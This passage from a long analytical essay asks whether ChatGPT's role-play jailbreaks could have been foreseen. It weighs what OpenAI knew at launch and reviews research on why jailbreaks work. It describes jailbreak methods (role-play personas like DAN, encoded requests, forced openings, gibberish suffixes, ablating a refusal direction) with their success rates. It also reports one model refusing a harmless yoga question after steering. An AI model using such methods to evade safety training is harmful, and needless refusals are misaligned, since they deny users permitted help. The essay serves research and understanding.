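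This objection applies strongly to "Simulators" and the nearest unblocked strategy. Both are general ideas about AI, and a reader had to add at least one step to get from them to a forecast about chatbots. The objection applies less to Tay, which was famous long before ChatGPT and which DeepMind's researchers were still citing in 2022, so people could recognize it as a relevant example without hindsight.

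The objection is weakest against Anthropic's paper. Ganguli and colleagues reported something their staff had seen a model do, so the resemblance to ChatGPT's jailbreaks cannot be due to a lucky guess. They also believed they had released the only public collection of attacks on a model made safe with RLHF. A company about to release such a model could have found the paper without searching through 200 texts.

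It is less clear that this work came from outside adversarial machine learning. Tom Brown, who had helped propose the image contest with no perturbation bound, co-authored Anthropic's paper. Perez and colleagues described their method as related to adversarial examples, and cited Szegedy's work when they warned that attacks might transfer between models. But both teams distinguished their work from gradient-based attacks on text. Perez and colleagues wanted questions that a real user might type, and Ganguli and colleagues called the unintelligible strings that gradient-based methods can produce a different kind of attack. Both teams attacked systems to find their faults, as the older field had, but they used ordinary sentences to do it.

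Even the best of these sources covered only characters, invented modes and imaginary situations without rules, not poems, "UwU" spelling or requests for negative examples. Still, a developer who had read about "4chan mode" could have spent an afternoon asking its own chatbot to play villains, and would have learned whether its safety training had the same weakness.

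## What OpenAI knew and expected at launch

Anthropic's employees found role-play attacks by informally trying to break their own model. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, people outside OpenAI were arguing about whether its employees had done the same. In an online discussion in December 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the jailbreaks had probably been an unpleasant surprise to OpenAI. The fullest reply, apparently by Paul Christiano, was that OpenAI very likely knew about such attacks and had defensible reasons to launch anyway. Both were guessing, because OpenAI had published little about how it tested the model.

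### Why Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was surprised

Yudkowsky's main evidence was how quickly the precautions failed. He thought OpenAI's staff believed they were trying hard, but that nobody on the team was "really creative about breaking stuff", let alone as creative as the whole internet.

Yudkowsky also drew on ChatGPT's statements about itself. ChatGPT often responded that it could not do something, then did it when a user rephrased the request. He supposed that OpenAI had trained it to make these denials and that the staff responsible thought the denials were mostly true. If so, the staff had mistaken a change in the model's answers for a change in its abilities.

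Christiano thought there was almost no chance of that, because nobody who understood the training method would expect it to remove an ability. He guessed that human trainers had written a few true denials, such as that the model could not browse the internet, and that the model had then copied the phrasing into false denials, which raters had sometimes preferred. Another participant noted that ChatGPT usually denied being able to produce random numbers, which OpenAI is unlikely to have taught it on purpose.

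Yudkowsky later accepted that OpenAI had not trained the denials in detail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, gave an explanation close to Christiano's in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). He said nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters had ranked it highly. The denials are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI misunderstood its model, and Yudkowsky's remaining argument is the one from speed.

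He also expected OpenAI's staff to say afterwards that they had seen the jailbreaks coming. He doubted that any of them had written down a prediction specific enough to be wrong if ChatGPT had turned out much harder to break. Without one, he thought, many would convince themselves that they had expected what happened. This makes his view hard to refute with later testimony, but he did describe evidence that would have changed his mind.

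### The proposal to publish hashes

Yudkowsky's simplest suggestion was that a company write down its predictions before a launch and circulate them internally, in enough detail that finding far fewer vulnerabilities than predicted would be a pleasant surprise. A company could also announce that it knew of reliable attacks, expected the public to find some immediately, and planned to keep the service running when they did.

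His most convincing version used hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Computing the string is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. To prove what it knew without teaching anyone the attacks, OpenAI could have written descriptions of its four best ones and published only the hashes on launch day. Once Twitter users had found the same attacks, it could have released the descriptions, and anyone could have checked them against the hashes.

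The company would have to add random characters to a description as short as "ask it to role-play" before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess the text and check their guess against the published hash. A company could also publish 500 hashes and reveal only the ones that made it look prescient. Publishing only four, as Yudkowsky suggested, makes this much harder.

A matching hash would prove only that the company knew about a kind of attack, not how soon it expected the public to find it. In his draft announcement, Yudkowsky therefore had the company predict that Twitter would probably find the attacks within a day, and say that it would treat any much worse ones users found as a valuable lesson. Publishing such an announcement would have committed OpenAI to predictions about what form the attacks would take, how easily users would find them and how severe they would be. OpenAI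 published nothing of the kind, so outsiders had to rely on its launch announcement and on what its staff said later.

### Why Christiano thought OpenAI knew

Christiano began with the launch announcement, in which OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". He thought it much more likely that OpenAI's staff knew some ways of asking would work than that they held any of the other views he suggested to Yudkowsky: that they had never seen the model comply and were only hedging, that they thought it complied at random about 1% of the time, or that they had found ways to make it comply but assumed Twitter users would not.

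He had found such attacks easy to discover himself. He also pointed out that Anthropic's staff had discovered role-play attacks through informal testing, and guessed that OpenAI's staff had too. He conceded that Twitter users had probably found funnier attacks than OpenAI had, and perhaps more reliable ones, but said this would not mean OpenAI had believed there were none.

Christiano also argued that a company could reasonably release a model with weak safeguards. He reasoned that ChatGPT added little convenience because anyone could find the same information with a search engine, and that it added even less if the user had to coax it and then got the answer as a poem. He thought OpenAI worried mainly about bad publicity and about the model nudging ordinary users in a bad direction. In his view, if people had to go out of their way to get an offensive answer, the safeguards had mostly dealt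 with both concerns.

Another of his reasons was that a visible failure attracts research. If OpenAI tried to make the model refuse and failed in public, its own researchers and its competitors would have a clear problem to work on. He thought companies should generally advertise such failures instead of hiding them.

Christiano expected OpenAI to reason that creative users would break the model and the company would learn from it. He was more sceptical of this argument, seeing some truth in it but suspecting that staff exaggerated it to justify launching sooner. In April 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Fortune (2023) that the company learned from how people used its technology.

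Another participant in the debate thought ChatGPT's design suggested that OpenAI wanted examples to learn from. ChatGPT sometimes marked a message in red as a possible violation and answered it anyway, next to a button for reporting mistakes. The reasoning was that a company that mainly wanted to stop bad answers would have withheld them. However, a company with an unreliable filter might also choose to warn users instead of blocking answers, so the design is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to collect examples.

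Christiano did not think jailbreaks changed the case for or against launching ChatGPT. He considered its tendency to make things up a much bigger problem, and perhaps a good enough reason to delay. He also worried that the launch would create hype and speed up a dangerous competition.

### What they disagreed about

Yudkowsky thought OpenAI lacked people who were better at breaking its precautions, but Christiano thought finding attacks was the easy part and that OpenAI had no working method for stopping them. To teach a model to avoid a subject, a company has to collect examples of people trying to get round the restriction. This is expensive, and Christiano suspected that OpenAI had more urgent commercial work.

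If Christiano was right, a longer list of attacks would not have made ChatGPT much safer in November 2022. It could still have affected whether OpenAI released the chatbot to everyone at once, but only if the company expected the attacks to do serious harm, and Christiano did not think they would.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views on whether OpenAI was surprised are easier to reconcile, because Christiano's argument is strongest on whether jailbreaks existed, while Yudkowsky's argument from speed is mainly about how easy jailbreaking was. Christiano said that a company does not need outside testers to learn whether attacks are possible, but that a public release helps it learn how effective the worst ones are. OpenAI could therefore have known that jailbreaks existed and still been surprised by how many jailbreaks people found, how well they worked or how quickly they spread.

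### What OpenAI wrote before the jailbreaks

The launch announcement is the best evidence of what the company expected, because OpenAI published it before the public had tried the model. Its warning about harmful instructions shows that OpenAI knew its safeguards would sometimes fail.

OpenAI also listed as a limitation that ChatGPT's answer could change if a user slightly reworded a prompt or repeated it. The model might claim not to know something, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI presented this as a problem with the model's knowledge, but the same weakness in its refusals would explain why pressing "try again" sometimes worked as a jailbreak. A reader who put the two limitations together could have predicted that method, though not the use of invented modes.

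OpenAI also asked users for feedback and said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur when nobody was attacking the model. It had evidently considered attacks but seems to have cared more about ordinary use, which fits Christiano's guess about its priorities.

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, published earlier in 2022, gave a more specific warning. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They suggested that its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and noted that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse. Leike and Christiano were among the paper's many co-authors, as were John Schulman and Sandhini Agarwal, who later spoke to Heaven about the launch.

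People at OpenAI therefore knew that training a model to be helpful also makes it helpful to people with bad intentions. Anthropic later gave the same explanation for its role-play attacks. But the InstructGPT result came from asking the model directly for toxic text, so OpenAI could not learn from it which indirect requests would get past a model that had learned to refuse.

OpenAI was also testing a stronger model, GPT-4, when it launched ChatGPT. According to the GPT-4 system card, the safety report published with that model in March 2023, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's launch. This suggests that the company had access to people who were good at breaking language models, though they were working on a different model and the report came out after the jailbreaks were famous.

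### What its staff said afterwards

Heaven interviewed four people who had helped build ChatGPT: Leike, Schulman, the scientist Liam Fedus, and Agarwal, who worked on policy. The interviews appeared in March 2023, when DAN was already widely known.

Agarwal told Heaven that many of the problems OpenAI found after the launch were jailbreaks. She said OpenAI had not "completely missed" them or found them very surprising, because users had to try "convoluted methods" to make the model say something bad. Leike also said the company had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible. Neither gave an example of a jailbreak OpenAI had found before the launch.

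These statements support Christiano only weakly, because Yudkowsky had predicted that staff would say something similar whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's staff expected the public to break ChatGPT within days. If they did expect it, there might be a 95% chance that they would later say they were not very surprised. If they did not, hindsight and loyalty to the company might still make the chance 60%. Hearing the statement should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 61%. This reason for doubt does not apply to the admission in the launch announcement.

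Agarwal's remark about convoluted methods is also hard to reconcile with what users did in the first week. Some DAN prompts were elaborate, but other users asked for a poem or insisted politely. In the same interview, she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that stopped ChatGPT from refusing. She may have meant that the prompts looked strange but took little skill to write. If she expected before the launch that strangeness would deter people, she underestimated how much they would enjoy it and how readily they would copy one another.

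### Testing before the release

Heaven writes that the team did nothing different to prepare ChatGPT for release, because it had used the same techniques as before and thought the standard it had set for earlier models was good enough. But Leike described some extra red teaming, in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Outside groups did the same, and trusted users with early access gave feedback. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI tested ChatGPT more than its earlier models but judged the results by the same standard.

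That standard was a comparison with models already in use. Agarwal said the tests had produced some unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. OpenAI considered GPT-3.5, which was already available, safe enough, so it did not regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk. Schulman similarly said that in OpenAI's "limited evaluations" the new model had been somewhat more factual and safer than others, and that this was enough to go ahead.

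The comparison was a sensible way to judge whether the model itself was more dangerous, since someone who wanted a harmful answer could already have tried GPT-3.5. It was less useful for predicting what the public would do, because OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers and had not promoted them to the public. The same weakness matters more when anyone can look for it in a free chat window.

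OpenAI also underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Meta had recently released two AI systems, BlenderBot, which flopped, and Galactica, which it withdrew after three days. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some OpenAI employees thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Two months after launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Agarwal told Heaven that this popularity had made problems the company already knew about much more urgent.

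Low expectations of this kind could have led OpenAI to underestimate how quickly the public would find jailbreaks, even if it knew how easy each one was. A small audience contains fewer people who will try role-play and fewer who will pass it on. But low expectations cannot be the whole explanation. Several methods were public by the end of the first day, long before ChatGPT had an audience of millions, so people would probably have found them even after a modest launch.

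OpenAI's expectations about severity held up better. Agarwal said that in the weeks after the launch, the team looked at the worst examples users had found and discussed how to fix them. Heaven mentions offensive songs and code for stealing credit card numbers among the outputs OpenAI tried to prevent. These were embarrassing, and some were potentially harmful, but participants in the December 2022 debate could not point to any damage jailbreaks had done. They had only a few weeks of evidence, however, and nobody had a reliable way to measure such damage.

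Schulman told Heaven that before launch his team had worried most about factual errors, and that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics. He thought better choices about training data could have reduced that problem.

### Whether adversarial examples entered the reasoning

None of the four people Heaven interviewed mentioned research on adversarial examples as a reason to expect jailbreaks. They reasoned from GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT, from their own tests and from the reactions of early users. Leike said it was very difficult to anticipate the real safety problems of a system before releasing it, so OpenAI put a lot of emphasis on watching how people used the model and responding. Carlini's argument would have given Leike a reason to expect at least one of those problems, jailbreaks, before release.

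Heaven uses the term "adversarial training" for OpenAI's post-launch work on jailbreaks. Months earlier, the InstructGPT paper had proposed something similar, suggesting that people could search for a model's worst behaviour and add what they found to its training data. It took this idea from research on offensive chatbots, not from the work on images.

OpenAI's staff knew the older research, since Zaremba, Sutskever and Schulman had co-written some of it. They may well have privately connected it to jailbreaks. Heaven's interviews were edited for length and written for general readers, so a passing reference to image classifiers could easily have been cut. Still, the reasons the staff gave for expecting jailbreaks, and for launching anyway, do not depend on the decade of work on adversarial examples.

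### The document that would settle it

The best evidence of what OpenAI knew would be its dated notes from the testing that Leike described, which it has not published. They should include the prompts that employees and outside groups tried, the model's answers, and what the people who approved the launch were told about them. If employees had made ChatGPT play a villain or enter an invented mode, the company knew the form of the attacks. If they had mostly asked for harmful material directly, Yudkowsky was right that they lacked imagination. Christiano's argument makes the first case more likely.

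Even a complete list of prompts would not show how quickly OpenAI expected the public to find them. Showing that would require a written estimate from before 30 November 2022, such as a launch memo that gave the chance of a public jailbreak in the first day or week. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had written such an estimate.

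## Whether role-play jailbreaks and adversarial examples have the same cause

The people at OpenAI who spoke about ChatGPT's launch gave several reasons for expecting jailbreaks, but adversarial examples were not among them. Whether that was an oversight depends partly on whether role-play jailbreaks and adversarial examples have the same cause. If they do, nine years of experiments on image classifiers were direct evidence about chat models, but a developer could reasonably have given those experiments less weight if the two kinds of attack are only analogous.

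Role-play jailbreaks and adversarial examples could share a cause in how developers train models or in what an attack changes inside a model. Researchers have studied both possibilities, and the case for a shared cause varies in strength.

### Why small changes fool image classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks' near-linear behaviour in many dimensions, which lets thousands of tiny changes to an input add up. They thought developers faced a trade-off, because networks that behave almost linearly are also easier to train. But this does not explain why a classifier gives any weight to patterns that people cannot see.

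Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it does so because those patterns help it get the right answer. By a feature they mean any number that a program can compute from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Take a classifier with two labels, y = +1 for "cat" and y = −1 for "dog", and rescale each feature f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

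E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over all pictures. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum covers every permitted δ.

Suppose a feature scores 0.5 on the first measure. If an attacker can lower the score by 0.1, the feature still points to the right label on average. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the score becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both kinds of feature, so an attacker can exploit the fragile ones.

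Ilyas and colleagues gave each photograph in CIFAR-10 a random new label, then altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier agreed with the new label. A person might see a dog labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. The new network must have learned to recognize ships mostly from changes that people can barely see.

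In a harder version, all pictures of the same class received the same wrong label, so the network learned the wrong answer from anything visible in them. The network still got 43.7% right.

These fragile features could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that exploits them in one will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that attacks transferred more often to the designs that had learned more from the mislabelled pictures.

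They allowed that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cited work by Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed some that do not exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful features at all.

### Why safety training fails on some requests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a user can write a prompt to which a refusal would break an instruction or be an implausible continuation.

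Wei and colleagues traced this conflict to the formula OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT. Roughly, that training maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text).

The reward reflects what human raters preferred, including their views on safety. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and the third rewards it for remaining a good text predictor. The coefficients β and γ weight these two terms. This training can produce a less safe model if a safer one would score worse on them. OpenAI published the formula before it launched ChatGPT, so a developer could have noticed the conflict in 2022 without knowing anything about image classifiers.

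To test the idea, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow. It then answered seven of 32 harmful requests. When they asked for a neutral greeting instead, it answered two, so the content of the opening seems to have mattered. In another attack, they told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of refusals, and it answered eight requests. When they reversed the rules, it answered none.

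Their second explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. GPT-4 can read text in a common computer encoding, probably because it saw plenty of such text in pretraining. Its safety training probably included few or no encoded requests, so GPT-4 may understand and answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, a model from Anthropic. They took the 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so the companies had already tried to make their models refuse such requests. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate:

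| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play prompt that did best on GPT-4 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request in encoded text | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one method works | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest attacks combined several simple tricks. One combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. It did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks.

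The results for encoded text support the second explanation. GPT-3.5 usually could not decode the text, so the attack failed. GPT-4 could decode it, and this greater ability made it vulnerable to an additional kind of attack.

Wei and colleagues attributed the success of role-play jailbreaks mainly to competing objectives. The DAN prompt gave many instructions for playing the character, which engaged the model's training to follow instructions. It also required answers to begin with the character's name, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening.

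However, the results for Claude suggest that mismatched generalisation also plays a part. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They tried four role-play prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website, of which three never worked and the fourth worked on only three of the 32 requests. If role-play succeeded only because of a conflict built into the training formula, extra training examples should not have stopped it so thoroughly. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same prompts, so it may have learned to reject that style of prompt without judging what the user wanted.

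Only mismatched generalisation has a close parallel in the research on images. Mądry and his colleagues had made nearly the same claim, that ordinary training produces good results on typical inputs but does not ensure them on others. An ordinary classifier has no obvious counterpart to competing objectives, because its only objective is to get the label right. A conflict does appear once developers add adversarial training, which usually sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary inputs. The training-based case for a shared cause is therefore stronger for encoded requests than for role-play.

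### Reasons to think the causes differ

A person can understand a role-play request, and a plausible story might persuade a human assistant to share something they would normally keep private. But no one would mistake a picture of a cat for guacamole because of a change to the image too small to see. Wei and colleagues likewise noted that jailbreaks tend to be readable, and that they bring out an ability the model has instead of causing an error.

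The comparison with people fits some jailbreaks better than others. Few human assistants would reveal a secret because someone threatened to take points from an imaginary character, yet many users reported that this worked on ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues used gradient search to find gibberish strings that also get chat models to comply, though the strings would not persuade a person. So although early jailbreaks were typically readable, a jailbreak does not have to be readable to work.

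If Ilyas and colleagues are right, role-play jailbreaks and adversarial examples both occur when a model does what it learned to do. A model playing a villain is continuing the text in character, as its developers trained it to. A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat as guacamole is, on their account, relying on a pattern that predicted the right answer in its training data. This looks like a malfunction only because people do not use that pattern, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. In both cases, training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted, so the fact that a role-playing model is following its training does not distinguish its failure from the classifier's.

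Yin, Ding and Liu dispute the parallel with vision models in *Alignment Is Not Sufficient* (November 2023). They argue that a vision model's purpose is to represent the world accurately, so better data brings it closer to what its developers want. A language model first learns to produce coherent text, and its developers add moral limits afterwards. They compare the drive to continue text to Freud's id, and the safety training to the superego. On this view, jailbreaks come from a conflict between two stages of training, which vision models do not have.

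Experiments by Yin and colleagues support the idea that coherence matters. Given an unfinished hostile sentence, an older OpenAI model completed an offensive joke before refusing to write one. Llama 2 resisted the same approach. The tokens it was most likely to produce next included a line break and the word "I", both of which let a model move smoothly into a refusal. When the researchers made those tokens less likely, Llama 2 complied.

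The paper is less convincing about vision models. Developers have struggled to make image classifiers robust, so better data has not solved the problem there either. Yin and colleagues also broke Llama 2, the most resistant model they tested, with computer-generated gibberish, which looks much more like an adversarial example than like role-play. Most of their evidence is single examples.

That gibberish attack suggests that the two explanations can apply to the same jailbreak. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that made a model begin by agreeing to a request. A gradient search finds the string, as it would find an adversarial perturbation for an image. Once the model has begun by agreeing, its training to continue text coherently leads it to go on and answer the request.

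### What the attacks change inside a model

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these lists separately for many harmful and many harmless requests, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. If the model's activations point strongly in that direction, it is processing the request as it usually processes harmful ones.

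Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters complied with 79% of harmful requests, up from 7%. The Llama 2 model of the same size complied with only 23% with its standard instructions in place, but 80% without them. The largest model in each family lost at most 1.4 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge.

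Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then examined a gibberish string that jailbroke the smallest Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful requests with the string, with random text of the same length, and with nothing added. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random text, but with the gibberish it fell to about the level seen for a harmless request. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The eight that contributed most to the refusal direction normally focused on the harmful request, but shifted to the gibberish when it was added. The researchers cautioned that they had studied one string on one model.

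In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) directly compared gibberish jailbreaks with role-play ones. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four open models, using 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well, they averaged the change it made to the model's activations and called the result a jailbreak vector.

The vectors were fairly similar. Ball and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would score very close to 0.

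They then took successful jailbreaks of every kind and subtracted one kind's vector while the model was processing them. If different jailbreaks worked in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector for gibberish should have done little to stop role-play. The percentages below show how many of the attacks still succeeded:

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
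| Gibberish string | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Role-play: amoral chatbot | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Role-play: evil confidant | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Poems | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Random | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Ball and colleagues also used the vectors to induce compliance. When they added the gibberish vector to ordinary harmful requests, the three models they tested complied with 79% to 93% of them. With the amoral chatbot vector, all four models complied, at rates from 50% to 87%. With a random vector, compliance never exceeded 19%.

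*JailbreakLens* (2024) reports a similar pattern for seven jailbreak methods on Llama and Vicuna models. The jailbreaks strengthened the parts of the model that favour agreement and weakened those that produce refusals.

These studies are good evidence that different jailbreaks have a similar effect, but not that they have the same cause. Every successful jailbreak has to stop the model refusing, so some of the same changes should appear however the attack works. Ball and colleagues also used a random vector as their control. A vector from a harmless rewording would have been a harder test, because some of the similarity may come just from adding text to the request.

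Their results also hint at differences between jailbreaks. Most of the attacks reduced a signal that Ball and colleagues interpreted as the model's perception of harm, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. Poems reduced it more than almost any other method but were not especially effective. The evil confidant jailbreak reduced it relatively little on Qwen and still worked on 97% of requests.

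Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate steps. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end of the request, where the signal for refusal is also strong, so they may have measured a mix of harm recognition and refusal. When they averaged over the whole prompt, the drop they measured was smaller in three of the four models.

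The claim that a single direction controls refusal is probably also too simple. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each. However, pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused.

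### How role-play stops a refusal

In August 2026, Chowdhury, Chang and Li published *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, a detailed study of role-play inside four open models. They wrote four role-play prompts and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Role-play reduced refusal rates from between 41% and 99%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to between 0% and 10%.

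For each model they measured the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Call this difference r for plain requests and d for the same requests inside a role-play prompt. The share of the original difference that survives is

(d · r) / (r · r).

A value of 1 means that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains in the original direction. In the three models where successful and failed jailbreaks could be compared, the value in successful jailbreaks was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When a model refused despite the role-play, the value just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less influence on the answer.

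For most of the models, the plain requests and the role-play prompts differed in more than role-play, because the plain requests came with a standard opening instruction that the role-play prompts lacked. However, Gemma never received that instruction, and its results showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues also restored the missing signal where the answer begins. With the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had got past them. This is strong evidence that the signal matters, although the researchers chose those settings using the same requests. Later edits, which they tested on new requests, also made the models refuse more harmless requests. One edit raised those refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

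This side effect is a reason to be cautious about the study by Ball and colleagues. They subtracted their vectors from successful jailbreaks, all of which asked for something harmful. If subtracting a vector makes a model refuse almost everything, it will stop every kind of jailbreak, even if the jailbreaks have different causes.

The persona was the least important part of the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested. They divided each prompt into a persona, a fictional or professional scenario, and a set of instructions about the answer. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12. The idea in "Simulators", that a different character might not refuse, therefore explains only part of the prompts' effect. But these prompts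 used settings such as military intelligence and academic analysis, and a character defined by having no rules, like DAN, might have a larger effect.

Arditi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that removing the refusal direction did not seem to otherwise change a model's personality. This is another sign that a model can stop refusing without becoming a different character.

Gibberish and role-play both weaken the signal for refusal just before the answer begins, but they may do so in different ways. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that the gibberish strings from Zou and colleagues' method dominate a model's attention unusually strongly, and that this effect is strongest for the strings that work on the most requests. It was rare in the other added strings the paper examined. Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect in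 Llama to three attention heads, but did not establish what those heads respond to.

These studies do not directly connect role-play to image classifiers. They compare role-play with gibberish, which resembles an adversarial image mainly because a similar search produces both. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines one possible link between gibberish and adversarial images, which is that both tend to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer between image classifiers by the fragile patterns the classifiers share. The 2025 paper seeks to explain the transfer of gibberish by how it moves a language model's activations, including along the refusal direction. Both explanations could be true, but the shared tendency to transfer does not prove that gibberish and adversarial images work for the same reason.

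### Whether protection carries over

If role-play and adversarial examples have the same cause, training a model against one might protect it against the other. The closest thing to a test comes from Anthropic's early models. Claude v1.3 resisted almost all the role-play that Wei and colleagues tried, but their best combination of other tricks worked on 84% of the requests. Zou and colleagues' gibberish strings also got past Claude 1 quite often, though they may have tested a slightly different version. Training against role-play evidently did not protect these models against attacks in general.

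Protection against one attack often does not extend to others that seem closely related. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the same strength as their adversarial changes. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network with no special training, although training on adversarial digits had given some protection. Gilmer and colleagues later fooled the best-defended digit classifier with kinds of changes that its training had not covered. If protection fails to carry over from one change of pixels to another, its failure to carry over from role-play to gibberish is weak evidence that the two have different causes.

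Researchers could train one copy of a model to resist only role-play and another to resist only gibberish, then test each copy on both attacks and on harmless requests. If each copy resisted both attacks and still answered the harmless requests, a shared cause would be much more likely. The harmless requests are essential because a model that had only learned to refuse more often would also resist both attacks. None of the studies described here included this experiment. Ball and colleagues came closest, but they edited the activations of models that were already trained instead of training new ones.

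## Whether the forecast that patches would fail has held

The history of broken defences for image classifiers implied a second forecast, that developers would patch their chatbots, attackers would adapt, and the patches would fail. Unlike the first forecast, this one can be checked against what happened after ChatGPT's launch. Carlini gave a blunt version of it in a talk to alignment researchers, quoted in Willison (2024). He said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem, and that his listeners had a harder problem and maybe less time.

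### Reasons for optimism in 2022

Some people who knew the training methods well were more optimistic. Jacob Hilton had led OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a model that cites web pages in its answers, and had built a chat version of it before he left the company. In the online discussion of December 2022, he predicted that making ChatGPT robust to jailbreaks, "enough so for practical purposes", would be easier than stopping it from making things up.

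Hilton thought that a model learns to make things up in pretraining, and that fine-tuning can strengthen the habit if the trainers' example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. To correct it, a developer has to reward the model for being right and for admitting doubt, in the right proportions. That signal is noisy, so the model needs many examples to learn from it. Raters also miss some errors, and so reward the model for misleading them. He expected that a model would need fewer examples to learn to resist jailbreaks, and that the difficulty would be generating attacks strong enough to train against.

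Christiano apparently also expected companies to solve the problem, despite the expense. Another participant, probably Yudkowsky, gave a reason to doubt this. He argued that pretraining builds an ability into many parts of a network, and removing it would mean changing all of them. Fine-tuning is likely to find a much simpler change that suppresses the ability when a request is in the usual form, and a request for a poem may bypass that change. He admitted that he could not check this. Later experiments by Arditi and colleagues fit his explanation fairly well, since removing a single direction from a model's activations brought back harmful answers with little effect on its other abilities.

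OpenAI was already trying what Hilton had in mind. Heaven reported in March 2023 that the company had one chatbot write attacks on another and added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. Agarwal said OpenAI also trained on jailbreaks it found elsewhere and used them for testing. Leike was "very optimistic" that this would help a lot. He thought OpenAI could make much of the jailbreaking far harder, but was not sure the problem would ever go away entirely.

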